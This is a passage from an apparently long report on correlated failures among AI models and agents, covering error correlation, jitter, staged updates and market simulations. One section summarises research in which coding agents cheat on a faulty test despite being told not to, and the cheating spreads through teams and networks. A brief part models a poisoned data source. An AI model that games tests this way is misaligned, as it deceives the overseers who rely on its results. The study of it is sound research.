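Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.36, both accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Reducing ρ to 0.26 lowers that to 8.2%. Reducing each model's error rate to 15% while leaving ρ at 0.36 lowers it more, to 6.8%.

Gorbett and colleagues found roughly this pattern in 15 open models. Pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second way of reading the models' judgments, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the choice of models matters a great deal, and the family name is a weak guide to choosing them.

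Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, propose a way to choose by measured difference. It needs only samples of the models' writing, with no answer key and no access to their internals:

1. Collect repeated responses from every model to the same 100 open-ended prompts.
2. For each pair of models, compress their responses separately and then joined together, as a program does when it makes a zip file. If one response helps to compress the other, they share patterns.
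3. Shuffle the characters of each response at random and compress again. Shuffling preserves length and the frequency of each character but destroys their order.
4. Remove from the original result whatever the shuffled versions predict. What remains reflects how the two models organise their text.

The distance in the second step is

[C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)] / the larger of C(x) and C(y)

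where C is the compressed size. If two responses compress to 400 and 500 bytes, and to 750 together, the distance is (750 − 400)/500 = 0.7. If they shared more patterns and compressed to 600 together, it would be 0.4.

Tieman and Markou applied this to 38 models and compared the models' mistakes on ten unrelated benchmarks. On all ten, pairs whose writing differed more shared fewer wrong answers, after controlling for accuracy and for how similar the responses were in meaning. The average correlation was a modest −0.22. Differences in meaning did not predict fewer shared mistakes once the researchers controlled for the compression measure, so two models can express very different opinions and still get the same questions wrong.

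Tieman and Markou also scored every possible group of five models, about half a million, and compared the 200 most varied groups with equally accurate ones. Under majority vote, the varied groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for the others. For separate operators, the more relevant result is that all five models failed on 0.39 fewer questions per 100 in the varied groups. They think the gains are small partly because today's models offer little variety to select from. They have not yet tested the measure on agents that use tools.

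A buyer who has test questions with known answers can measure how often models fail on the same ones. *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) picked teams of three from 11 small open models. It scored each team on its members' accuracy, how rarely they failed on the same questions, and how differently they spread their confidence over the answer options. The teams' combined answers were right 75.5% of the time, compared with 74.7% for teams picked on accuracy alone and 71.9% for random teams. Most of the improvement over random teams came from selecting for accuracy.

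A regulator could use such measurements to rewrite a cap so that it limits the share of operators using any group of models that fail together, regardless of which companies make them. The Google and Writer models would then count as one. The regulator would have to test the models on the cases that matter, such as false headlines for trading agents, and repeat the tests as providers update their models.

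### How contact undoes variety

Models that start out different may not stay different once they can see each other's work. In *The Interaction Tax*, Ann, Liu and Tan (2026) gave teams of agents 11 optimization problems, such as packing circles into a space or finding a short route through many cities. The teams used Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model was the best on at least one problem. Every single-model team scored zero on at least one problem, while the mixed team never did.

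The mixed teams lost much of this advantage when their members read one another's full solutions. After one round, the average distance between solutions fell from 0.315 to 0.229. In three formats where agents revised or criticised each other's work, discussion helped teams of copies, but mixed teams did worse than if their members had worked alone. In a fourth format, agents proposed solutions without seeing each other's, and another agent combined them. Mixed teams did slightly better with this format than without it.

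Discussion did help when an agent could point to a specific fault that was easy to repair. In one problem with a weight limit, mixed teams that debated met the limit in all ten runs, while teams of copies met it in two of ten. When the broken rule was hard to locate, the mixed teams that debated succeeded in none of ten runs, while the copies succeeded in six. The size of these effects is uncertain because Ann and colleagues ran most conditions only five times, and the measured benefit of mixing models came largely from one mathematical problem.

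Bad behaviour can spread by the same route. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade cheating, and an honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. Agents running GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected nearly all of the cheats, 34% of the agents who saw one then cheated.

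Vaid then built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round afterwards to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

Variety might slow this kind of failure, as resistant rice slowed the spread of blast, because models differed in how readily they copied. Every OpenAI model that Vaid tested cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, but Claude Opus 5.5 never did, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. However, the networks contained only one model, so they do not show how much a mixture would help. Vaid also cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than one of OpenAI's, so a model that resists one kind of cheating may not resist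 another.

Having honest neighbours did not by itself prevent agents from cheating. Each network included 64 planted agents that always submitted correct code. Cheating still reached 30% when these agents stayed silent, but it was only 12% after three rounds when they posted warnings that named the faulty test. In a separate experiment, cheating rose from 0% to 14% when agents saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test, presumably because this showed that honest code would not pass.

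A platform that wants to preserve variety could hide agents' work from one another until all of them have committed to an answer, while still passing on specific warnings about faults. This rule would be harder to apply where agents must see one another's actions to do their job, as in a market with public prices.

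## Spreading out the timing and thresholds of automatic rules

Agents in a public market cannot avoid seeing the same prices, but they don't all have to react at the same time or price. With parameter dispersion, each agent follows a common rule with a slightly different threshold, target or delay. This doesn't change the underlying model, so it can help even when every operator uses the same model. Network engineers have long used a form of parameter dispersion to stop computers from overloading a server by all contacting it at once.

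### Random delay before a retry

When a program's request to a server fails, it usually tries again. If the request failed because the server was overloaded, immediate retries keep the server overloaded. Many programs therefore use exponential backoff, which doubles the wait after each failure up to some maximum. *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, from the Amazon Builders' Library, explains that this is not enough because programs whose requests failed together wait equally long and then overload the server again. Amazon's remedy is jitter, a random change to each program's wait.

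Suppose 1,000 clients lose their connection at once and the server can handle 50 requests a second. If they all retry in the same second, 50 get through and 950 fail. If the rest keep retrying together, it takes 20 rounds and 10,500 requests to serve everyone. With waits that double from one second to a maximum of 60, the last clients get through after about 14 minutes, although the server has been busy for only 20 seconds. If each client instead retries at a random moment in the next 60 seconds, about 17 requests arrive each second, give or take 4, so every client almost certainly gets through on its first retry.

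The delay has to suit the number of clients. If 10,000 clients spread their retries over 60 seconds, about 167 retries arrive each second, more than three times what the server can handle. The clients would need to spread them over at least 200 seconds.

Jitter usually reduces the number of requests but slows the work somewhat. *The default jitter* (cosmo-grant) summarises a simulation by Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), in which clients competed to write data. With "full jitter", where each client picks a random wait between zero and the current maximum, the work took about 2.5 times as long as with immediate retries but needed a third as many requests. *Exponential Backoff And Jitter* (Brooker) reports that most AWS software kits now support the method. A client cannot know when the others will retry, and *Jitter* (Brooker, 2015) describes randomness as a way to avoid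 systematically doing the wrong thing when there is too little information to do the right thing.

Large systems still fail because they lack jitter. During a Google Cloud outage in June 2025, tasks that were restarting overloaded a database they all depended on. In an account that its customer Ventrata reposted, Google blamed a "herd effect" and said the software lacked randomized backoff. Recovery in one large region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes.

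Delay alone cannot solve a lasting overload. *What is Backoff For?* (Brooker, 2022) gives the example of a website with a million customers who each visit about once a day. If the site can't handle that traffic, delaying each retry (backoff) only postpones the work, because new customers keep arriving. Backoff does reduce the load when a few clients each wait for one request to finish before sending the next. Similarly, spreading agents' sales over a week instead of an hour helps the market only if new buyers arrive in the meantime or the agents end up selling less.

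Jitter also helps with scheduled work, and at least one AI provider already applies it to agents. Anthropic shifts the start times of recurring tasks in Claude Code, its coding agent, so that the agents don't all call its servers at once. A recurring task usually starts late by up to half the interval between runs, capped at 30 minutes. An hourly task, for example, might always run at 17 minutes past the hour. Anthropic's software sets the delay, so operators don't have to cooperate or know about one another.

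In Claude Code, a task that runs at regular intervals keeps the same delay every time. Amazon likewise gives each machine a fixed delay for scheduled work instead of picking a new random one each time. If an overload still occurs, it repeats in a pattern that engineers can trace.

### How independent timers fall into step

Timers can synchronize even if they start at different times. *The Synchronization of Periodic Routing Messages* (Floyd and Jacobson, 1994) describes this happening in routers, the machines that direct traffic through a network. At Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in 1988, each router sent the others an update about the available routes every 120 seconds. Within hours of a restart after a failure, they were all sending their updates at the same time.

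In Floyd and Jacobson's model, this happens because a router restarts its timer only after it has sent its own message and processed any that arrived in the meantime. If two routers send at nearly the same moment, each also has to process the other's message, so they restart their timers together. Larger groups take longer because they have more messages to process. In the simulations, each message took 0.11 seconds, so a group of five fell behind a lone router by roughly 0.4 seconds per round. The group keeps falling behind until it sends at nearly the same time as another router, which then joins the group.

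Random variation in the timers can break up a group. A router leaves if its wait happens to be short enough that it sends its message and restarts its timer before the others begin. Whether groups grow or break up depends on the amount of variation and the number of routers, and the change is abrupt. In the analysis, when each wait varied by up to 0.11 seconds either way, the network went from almost never synchronized to almost always synchronized at about nine routers. With 0.3 seconds, this happened at about 22. A test with a few agents can therefore miss a problem that appears when one more joins.

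Spreading out timers takes more randomness than one might expect. Floyd and Jacobson found that groups broke up quickly if the random variation was at least ten times the processing time. Their simplest recommendation is to draw each wait at random from between 0.5 and 1.5 times the usual wait, or 60 to 180 seconds for a 120-second timer.

Another remedy is a timer that incoming messages don't affect. This prevents routers from synchronizing one another, but routers that restart together after a power cut stay synchronized because nothing separates their timers.

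AI agents that wait exactly ten minutes after finishing each job could have the same problem as the routers. A slow shared service would delay all the agents that use it, so they would finish and restart their timers at about the same time. Scheduling jobs by the clock, with a different fixed delay for each agent, avoids this. If the wait starts when the last job ends, drawing a new random delay each time is safer.

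### Releasing updates in stages

Agents can also fail together because they all receive the same faulty update. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent an update that crashed Windows computers around the world, about 8.5 million of them according to Cybersecurity Dive. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says the company released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, and that computers that were offline during those 78 minutes were not affected.

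CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to an update that checked a 21st value when the program supplied only 20. Trying to read the missing value crashed Windows. Earlier tests did not reveal the problem because they allowed any value in the 21st place.

CrowdStrike already released new versions of its main software in stages, starting with its own staff and then early adopters, but it had not done this for this type of update, which was meant for responding quickly to new attacks. After the outage, it began sending these updates to a small test group first and then to larger and larger groups, pausing after each to look for problems. Customers can also choose when and where to install them. If the first group had contained 1% of the affected computers and CrowdStrike had stopped there, about 85,000 would have crashed.

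Staging can therefore reduce the total number of failures, whereas jitter mainly spreads the same work over time. This reduction depends on someone noticing the fault before the next group receives the update. A crash is obvious, but an updated hiring model that gives good applicants slightly lower scores could pass through every stage unnoticed. Even then, an AI provider that updated its model in stages would avoid changing every operator's agent on the same day.

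Staging delays useful updates as well as faulty ones, which matters most for urgent security fixes. Cloudflare, which runs network services for websites, had two outages in late 2025 after changes reached its entire network within seconds. It concluded that such speed is often useful but rarely necessary. It has since built a system that releases configuration changes gradually and reverses them automatically if something goes wrong. A platform can also require staging. Under *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025), security companies in Microsoft's partner programme must release updates to Windows computers gradually and monitor the results.

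### A market of AI wealth advisers

Saurabh Kohli tested whether spreading out trades and thresholds would stop AI wealth advisers from selling together. His simulated market contains 20 large American stocks and, in most runs, about 3,000 agents that each manage one client's money. He built the stocks' underlying returns from 8,312 real trading days between 1990 and 2022, sampled in blocks averaging 20 days so that turbulent periods stayed together. In the baseline, the agents hold 5% of the market.

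Each simulated day has four steps:

1. Every agent forms a view of each stock. The view combines an element common to all models, one specific to the provider and one specific to the client, plus a tendency to expect recent returns to continue.
2. If the client talks to the agent that day, the agent adjusts its target portfolio to match its view. The chance of a conversation is 25% after a typical market move and 70% after one four times as large.
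3. Automatic risk rules run for the agents that have them, whether or not the client talks to the agent.
4. The agents trade immediately, and their combined orders move prices.

The two risk rules are a volatility target and a loss rule. Half of the agents use the volatility target, which cuts their stock holdings when measured volatility rises above a set level. With a target of 12% and measured volatility of 15%, an agent keeps 12/15, or 80%, of its usual holdings. Thirty percent of agents use the loss rule, which halves a client's holdings once the portfolio has fallen 15% below its peak.

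The effect on prices grows with the square root of the agents' outstanding net selling, so four times as much selling lowers prices twice as far. The market absorbs 5% of the remaining net selling each day.

Kohli measures harm by how much the agents' own trading lowers the market index over five-day periods. The tail loss is the fall that only the worst 1% of these periods exceed. It was 1.41% in the baseline, 0.62% when agents held 1% of the market, and 2.16% when they held 15%.

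Ordinary volatility barely changed, from 19.5% a year without agents to 19.7% when they held 15% of the market, so a regulator that watched only volatility would miss the risk.

Kohli also simulated an older kind of automated adviser with the same views. It reviewed each client once every 21 trading days, on a staggered schedule, and checked the risk rules only then. The AI agents' tail loss was about 1.5 to 1.9 times that of the older advisers, although the estimates are imprecise. The older advisers were safer partly because they acted slowly and at different times.

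### Two effective investors

Kohli's model also limits how independent the agents' views can be. He assumes that 40% of the variation in an agent's view is specific to the client. Of the remaining 60%, he attributes 48% to an element common to all providers, based on estimates by Ross and colleagues. The views of two agents then have a correlation of 0.6 if they share a provider, and 0.6 × 0.48, or 0.288, if they don't.

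With today's chatbot usage, two random users share a provider 66% of the time, so the average correlation is

0.66 × 0.6 + 0.34 × 0.288 = 0.494

By the effective-number formula, any number of such agents is equivalent to at most 1/0.494, or about 2.0, independent investors. Dividing the agents among providers in proportion to what companies spend on each raises the limit to 2.7. Giving every agent its own provider would raise it only to 1/0.288, or about 3.5.

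### How the remedies compared

Kohli compared each remedy with a baseline run without it, using the same market history, clients and underlying views in both. The table shows the percentage change in the tail loss and the change in clients' yearly return after trading costs and a deduction for risk. The margins are 95% intervals. An agent with a turnover of 1 trades the value of its portfolio once a year, which is close to the baseline rate.

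| Remedy | Change in tail loss | Change in client return (basis points a year) | Turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | 0% ± 5 | +3 ± 22 | 1.10 |
| More weight on each client's circumstances | +6% ± 3 | +41 ± 13 | 1.09 |
| Strong random noise in each agent's views | +12% ± 4 | −226 ± 26 | 11.33 |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% ± 6 | +40 ± 13 | 0.60 |
| Varied rule parameters | −52% ± 6 | −2 ± 28 | 0.96 |
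| Limit on agents' total trading | −35% ± 4 | 0 ± 21 | 0.95 |
| The last three combined | −63% ± 4 | +36 ± 34 | 0.57 |

Varying the parameters was the most effective single change in the table. Kohli gave agents different volatility targets and loss thresholds, and varied how much past data their risk models used. Suppose three agents all have a volatility target of 12%, and measured volatility rises from 9% to 12% and then to 15%. None of them sells during the first rise, and all of them cut their holdings by 20% during the second. If their targets are 9%, 12% and 15% instead, average holdings fall by 8.3 percentage points during the first rise and 11.7 during the second. Average holdings still end up at 80% of normal, but the agents never sell as much at once.

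Spreading trades over five days lowered the tail loss by less, but it also reduced turnover by about 40%, which saved clients trading costs. Some of the delayed trades presumably became unnecessary before the agents finished them. In Brooker's account, delay can help beyond the short term in this way, by reducing the total amount of work.

Unlike the other measures, the trading limit requires someone to know what all the agents are doing. When their combined trading exceeds 20% of a day's normal volume, the limit holds it to 10%. Used alone, it applied on 14.6% of days. A tighter version lowered the tail loss by 59% but restricted trading on more than half of all days. Combined with varied parameters and slower trades, the limit applied on only 0.7% of days.

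Together, the three remedies left 37% of the tail loss. They would have left 24% (0.48 × 0.76 × 0.65) if they had worked independently, so they partly prevent the same sales. The combination still cut the tail loss by 59–70% under 14 alternative assumptions, including a different law of price impact and twice as many agents.

The combination's effect on clients is less certain. In those further tests, the estimates ranged from a loss of 103 basis points a year to a gain of 273, and none was distinguishable from zero, so the simulations cannot rule out a modest cost. They cannot rule one out for varied parameters alone either, because the interval in the table includes a loss of up to 30 basis points a year.

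Kohli also replayed real market crises with agents holding 10% of the market. In the 2020 crash, the agents deepened a 39.7% fall by 8.6 percentage points. The combined remedy reduced this additional fall to 2.5 points, with a wide margin of error. In 2008, the agents did not lower the market's lowest point, because they sold early and had begun buying again before the market reached it.

### Why different views did not prevent joint selling

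Using ten equal providers made no difference because the agents' views mostly lead them to move money between stocks. An agent that comes to prefer one company buys its shares and sells others, which has little effect on the overall market. For the whole market to fall, many agents must reduce their total holdings at once, and the risk rules make them do this. Two agents with different models still sell together if they have the same volatility target and measure volatility in the same way.

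Adding random noise to the agents' views fails for the same reason. It leaves the risk rules synchronized, and the noise averages out across thousands of agents, so the common part of their views stays as strong as before. It also makes each agent trade on meaningless changes in its own view. At the strongest setting, turnover rose about elevenfold and cost clients 226 basis points a year. At a quarter of that strength, the noise still cost clients 38 basis points a year and did not reduce the tail loss.

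Kohli's explanation for why making views less alike can even deepen a market-wide fall depends on the square-root law. Suppose agents with similar views have bought 4 more units of stock A than they sold, and sold 4 more units of stock B than they bought. A's price is then √4, or 2, above its normal level, and B's is 2 below. If risk rules now sell one more unit of each, A's price falls to √3, or 1.73, above normal, and B's to √5, or 2.24, below. The average fall is about 0.25. If the agents' views had differed enough for their earlier trades to cancel out, selling one unit of each would lower both prices by 1.

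Kohli uses this mechanism to explain the personalisation result in the second row of the table, and it may also explain the harm from noise. The personalisation result is less secure than the finding that provider diversity fails. When he replaced the square-root law with one in which each additional sale lowers prices by the same amount, the apparent benefit of similar views became too small to distinguish from zero.

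Views matter more for individual stocks, where many agents may crowd into the same few companies. Kohli recommends both model diversity and personalisation to counter this, but his results more strongly support personalisation, which reduced the agents' largest distortions of stocks' relative prices by 10–15%. Provider diversity reduced them by about 5% when agents traded more heavily on their views, and had no measurable effect in the baseline.

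### When one provider's model is corrupted

Provider diversity did help when a false signal affected only one provider. Kohli made one provider's models too pessimistic for five days, as a poisoned data source might. Compared with the same market without the error, the market fell by 105 basis points when that provider served 80% of agents, 67 when it served 40%, and 19 when it served 10%.

With ten equal providers, such errors might also happen more often. If each provider were as likely to be corrupted as the dominant one, there would be ten chances of a 19-point fall instead of one chance of a 105-point fall. Having ten providers helps avoid a large fall that the market cannot absorb, but it may not reduce the total damage over time.

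When the false signal reached every provider, diversity gave no protection. The market fell by 122 basis points with today's chatbot market shares and by 128 with ten providers of equal size. Combining varied parameters, slower trades and a trading limit reduced the fall from 122 basis points to 64, because it also restrained the sales that followed the initial error.

### Volatility rules and loss rules

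The best remedy depends on which risk rule the agents use. Kohli ran separate simulations in which agents held 10% of the market and all followed the same type of rule.

| Remedy | All agents use a volatility target | All agents use a loss rule |
|---|---|---|
| Varied rule parameters | −65% ± 20 | −8% ± 12 |
| Trades spread over five days | −19% ± 14 | −34% ± 17 |

A simple calculation suggests the opposite. Risk models estimate volatility from squared daily returns. If selling lowers the market by 5% in one day, it adds 25 (5²) to the sum of squares, whereas five daily falls of 1% add only 5 in total. Slower selling should therefore make volatility rules less likely to trigger, but it should not affect rules triggered by losses, because the total loss is 5% either way.

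The calculation assumes that the agents react to volatility caused by their own sales. In the full simulation, most of the volatility comes from the underlying market, and slower trading does not change that part. Giving agents different targets changes how they respond to it.

The calculation also assumes that each sale lowers prices permanently. In the full simulation, the market gradually absorbs sales, so spreading out a large one reduces the total fall and triggers fewer of the other agents' loss rules. Varying the loss threshold adds little because clients already reach it at different times. A portfolio with 90% in stocks loses 15% when stocks fall by about 17%, while one with 30% in stocks loses that much only after a 50% fall.

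Wang and Saxena's market, where every agent had the same 3% stop-loss, lacked this natural variety. If those agents had also bought at similar prices, different thresholds might have helped them more than they helped Kohli's agents.

### What a regulator could measure

Kohli's results also suggest that counting providers is a poor way to predict market-wide selling. He simulated 240 economies with randomly chosen features and used the first half of each simulation to forecast the tail loss in the second half. Provider concentration had no predictive value, while agents' share of the market explained 23% of the variation in tail loss among the economies he held out for testing.

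An index built from trading data explained 56%:

index = 10,000 × Y × σ × √s / (1 − κ)

Here Y is the strength of price impact, σ is the market's daily volatility, and s is the typical size of the agents' combined daily trading relative to normal volume. The last term, κ, is the further percentage fall that agents cause by reacting to a 1% fall. If κ is 0.5, an initial 1% fall leads to another 0.5%, then 0.25% and so on, for a total of 2%. If κ is 1, each further fall is as large as the last, so the total keeps growing. In these economies κ was usually small, and leaving it out did not weaken the forecast.

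To calculate the index or enforce a trading limit, a regulator would need the agents' combined trades but not each client's. Kohli proposes that platforms add up their clients' trades and combine the totals, with random noise added to hide individual clients. With 10 million clients, the trading limit worked as well on the noisy totals as on exact ones. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, the noise triggered the limit on an additional 23% of days.

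### Limits of the simulation

Kohli's agents follow fixed rules and are not language models. He based the correlation between their views on measurements of real models, but those views normally lead them to make only small shifts between stocks. Wang and Saxena's language models often sold an entire holding after one headline, and spreading out the thresholds of a separate risk rule would not have prevented those sales. Kohli's simulation also moves in daily steps, so it cannot show whether the same remedies would stop a crash that takes minutes.

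The market is simplified, with 20 equally sized American stocks and no bonds or less frequently traded assets. The 5% share that agents hold is an assumption, because nobody yet has large-scale data on how such agents trade.

Other investors do not adapt in the simulation, although real ones would. Some might buy when they saw agents selling for mechanical reasons, which would reduce the fall in prices. Others might learn that agents take five days to complete a large sale, and might then sell on the first day to get ahead of them, which would concentrate much of the selling again.

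## What randomization and diversity cost, and who would pay

In Saurabh Kohli's simulation, strong random noise cost clients 226 basis points a year, but uniformity can cost operators money too. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that two firms can both be worse off after adopting a shared ranking that is more accurate than their own, even without a shock or attack.

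### Two firms and one shared ranking

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. They hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm's ranking, which is the same for both firms.

An example with invented numbers shows how both firms can lose. Suppose three candidates are worth 10, 1 and 0 to either firm. A good ranking puts them in that order, and a bad one moves the best candidate to last place. Each firm's own ranking is good half the time, independently of the other firm's, while the algorithm's is good 70% of the time. The table gives a firm's average gain.

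| | Other firm ranks for itself | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm ranks for itself | 4.25 | 3.85 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 5.65 | 4.00 |

Both firms adopt the algorithm because each does better with it, whatever the other does. Each then averages 4.00, instead of the 4.25 it would average if both ranked candidates themselves. With the algorithm, the firm that hires first averages 7.3, but the second averages only 0.7 because it makes the same mistake and never gets the best candidate. With separate rankings, the first firm averages 5.5 and the second averages 3, since the second can hire the best candidate whenever the first overlooks that person. Both firms overlook the best candidate 25% of the time with separate rankings and 30% of the time with the algorithm.

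The trap exists only when the algorithm is moderately better, which here means right between about 68% and 75% of the time. Both firms would gain from sharing a more accurate algorithm, while with a less accurate one, a firm whose competitor already used it would do better with its own ranking. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare the result to Braess's paradox, in which a new road slows everyone down because too many drivers take it.

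They prove that such a trap exists, however accurate the firms' own rankings are, if two conditions hold:

1. When two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice is better on average than its own second choice.
2. The firm that hires second does better when the first firm's ranking is less accurate, because a less accurate competitor leaves better candidates behind.

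Both conditions always hold in one standard model of ranking errors. They also hold for three candidates whose scores have normally distributed errors. In another standard model, sharing a ranking makes no difference. In one test with 15 candidates and more frequent extreme errors, the second firm could do better by sharing its competitor's ranking than by using an equally accurate one of its own.

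The loss can also be very small. In an example with three firms and four candidates, adopting the algorithm lowered each firm's average gain from about 0.552 to 0.551. In another, with two firms and three candidates, the total gain fell by about 4%. A firm would struggle to notice either loss in its own hiring records.

In the invented example, the two firms together gain the most, 9.5, when exactly one of them uses the algorithm, compared with 8.5 if neither uses it and 8 if both do. But the firm without it gets 3.85, so it would adopt the algorithm too unless the other firm paid it at least 0.15. A coin flip to decide who may use the algorithm would give each firm 4.75 on average. The loser would still gain by breaking the agreement, so someone would have to enforce it.

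### Independent judgement and added noise

*Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) extends this comparison to many firms and to applicants who prefer some firms to others. Firms can only estimate each applicant's true value, and they either share one estimate or each make their own. Each firm makes an offer to every applicant whose estimate is above a cut-off, and applicants take the offer they like best.

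When firms make their own estimates, an applicant gets a job if the highest of these estimates clears the cut-off. With many firms, each applicant's highest estimate exceeds their true value by about the same amount, so the market hires almost exactly the best applicants, even if every firm is a poor judge. This holds only if very large errors are rare enough, as they are with a normal distribution. Otherwise, one extreme overestimate can put a weak applicant ahead of a strong one.

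The benefit to applicants is less clear. The number of jobs is fixed, and separate estimates favour people who can submit many applications, as in Kim and colleagues' hiring simulation. Separate estimates also make strong applicants less likely to go without a job but more likely to work at a firm that isn't their favourite, whereas everyone hired under a shared estimate gets their favourite firm.

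The improvement in hiring comes from new information, which a random draw does not supply. Suppose every firm adds its own random number to the same shared score. By Peng and Garg's reasoning, when there are many firms, each applicant's largest random number is about the same, so firms still hire the applicants with the highest shared scores. A good applicant whom the shared model scores too low still gets no job, and the noise makes other applicants less likely to get their favourite firm. Lotteries near a cut-off avoid part of this problem because employers deliberately ignore small differences in score.

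### When agreement between agents is useful

Ross and colleagues measured both the benefits and the dangers of agents that behave alike. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios, five times each. The scenarios varied in the gap between price and true value, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' opinions. For each model, they removed the part of its trading that the gap explained, then measured how closely the remainders moved together in each of the 21 pairs of models.

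Pairs of more capable models were more strongly correlated. A statistical model based on a pair's capability and whether the two shared a provider explained 47% of the variation in correlation between pairs when capability was measured by people's votes on chatbot answers, and 58% when it was measured by a test of knowledge and reasoning. Sharing a provider made no measurable difference, but few pairs shared one, so the test could easily have missed an effect. The pairs also overlap, since each model appears in six of them.

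This part of the models' trading had a variance of 0.021 for a single model, and averaging over any number of models could not reduce it below 0.010.

In the simulated market, a stock's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90, and the agents received a slightly inaccurate estimate of it. As AI agents replaced traders who bought and sold at random, the price stayed closer to the true value. With only AI agents trading, the average error was 1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini had the lowest error because it traded most aggressively when the price differed from its estimate.

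False commentary reversed this benefit and raised the error to five to seven times that of random traders. With AI agents alone, the share of orders that moved the price in the right direction fell from 100% to 68% for the Gemini model, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet, the most capable of the three.

The AI agents were both informed and alike, so comparing them with random traders doesn't separate the two advantages. Informed agents with independent errors would presumably have priced the stock at least as well. Added noise would therefore do its harm by weakening the agents' response to good information, and it would do so every day. Suppose agents close 20% of the gap between price and value in each round, leaving 11% after ten rounds. If half of their orders became random, they would close 10% per round, leaving 35%. When the information is false, the same noise halves how hard the agents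 push the price in the wrong direction.

Ross and colleagues' figures roughly show when this exchange is worthwhile. If the random traders' average error is 1, the AI agents' error is 5 to 7 under false commentary and between 0 and 1 otherwise. A market of random traders would certainly have the lower average error if false commentary reached every agent more than 14–20% of the time. If it is much rarer, the agents probably price the stock better on average. But average error doesn't capture all the harm, because a single crash can bankrupt people, and years of slightly better prices would not compensate them.

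Other remedies avoid much of this daily cost. In Kohli's simulation, varied risk thresholds had no measurable effect on clients' returns. An agent that waits for an unsourced report to be confirmed, as Luna did with the hoaxes, still responds to confirmed news.

### When the safest choice for each is dangerous for all

The operator that pays for variety may receive little of the protection it provides. Beale, Rand and colleagues (2011) studied this problem among banks in *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*. A bank reduces its own risk by spreading its money across several assets. But if every bank holds the same mix of assets, a loss large enough to ruin one bank will ruin the others too.

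Suppose two banks can each invest in two assets. In any year, each asset has an 8% chance of losing 20% of its value and a 2% chance of losing 50%, independently of the other. A bank fails if it loses at least 30% of its portfolio. A bank that holds only one asset fails when that asset loses 50%. A bank that splits its money evenly between the two fails only if one asset loses 50% and the other loses at least 20%.

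| Portfolios | Each bank's chance of failure | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|---|
| Each bank holds a different asset | 2% | 0.04% |
| One holds a single asset, the other splits evenly | 2% and 0.36% | 0.20% |
| Both split evenly | 0.36% | 0.36% |

An even split is the safest choice for each bank, whatever the other does. But if both banks split evenly, they fail together nine times as often as they would with separate assets. With these numbers, separate assets are better for society only if the failure of both banks does more than about 12 times the damage of one failure.

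Using the best available AI model is like choosing the even split. An operator that picks a less accurate model in order to be different bears all the extra mistakes, just as the bank that moves to a single asset raises its own risk from 0.36% to 2%. The lower chance of a joint failure benefits everyone, including competitors that kept the better model.

### When competition rewards being different

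In some markets, operators have a selfish reason to differ. *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (Raghavan, 2024) studies producers who use AI to create content and earn less when others create the same thing. Suppose two producers each choose between a type of content worth 3 and one worth 2, and they share the value equally if they choose the same type. If both choose the more valuable type, each earns 1.5, so either could earn 2 by switching to the less valuable type.

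If a competitor chooses the type worth 3 with probability p, a producer earns 3(1 − p/2) on average by choosing that type and 2(1 − (1 − p)/2), or 1 + p, by choosing the type worth 2. These are equal at the equilibrium, p = 4/5. But the total value of the types that at least one producer makes is highest at p = 3/5. This total averages 3.0 if both always choose the more valuable type, 3.6 at p = 4/5 and 3.8 at p = 3/5. Competition therefore provides three quarters of the possible gain over both always choosing the more valuable type.

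Raghavan proves that variety increases with more competitors or a larger penalty for similarity, but generally not beyond what is best for society. In these markets, competitors acting in their own interest always achieve at least half of the best possible total value. They produce the ideal amount of variety when only a unique product earns anything.

The proofs assume that users of one model can adjust how evenly they spread their choices across its answers but cannot change how the model ranks those answers. Raghavan tested this with Scattergories, a game in which players name, for example, a fish that starts with S and score only if nobody else gives the same answer. Changing the prompt altered a model's ranking very little, but switching models could alter it a great deal. The best model also depended on the number of players, so a model that does worse on an ordinary benchmark may still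 attract users.

This incentive disappears when similarity does not harm the operator. Raghavan's example is teachers who use AI to write homework problems. They have no reason to avoid similar problems until some of them publish solutions online, where other teachers' students can find them.

| Market | Who loses when agents act alike | Likely effect of self-interest |
|---|---|---|
| Booking slots and charging points | The operators whose agents collide | Variety, if the agents can randomize |
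| Advertising and other creative work | The producers, who share the same customers | Variety, though often too little |
| Choosing individual stocks | Traders who pay more for crowded shares | Some variety in opinions |
| Automatic risk rules | All investors, mainly in rare crises | Uniformity |
| Screening of job or loan applicants | Mostly the applicants | Uniformity |

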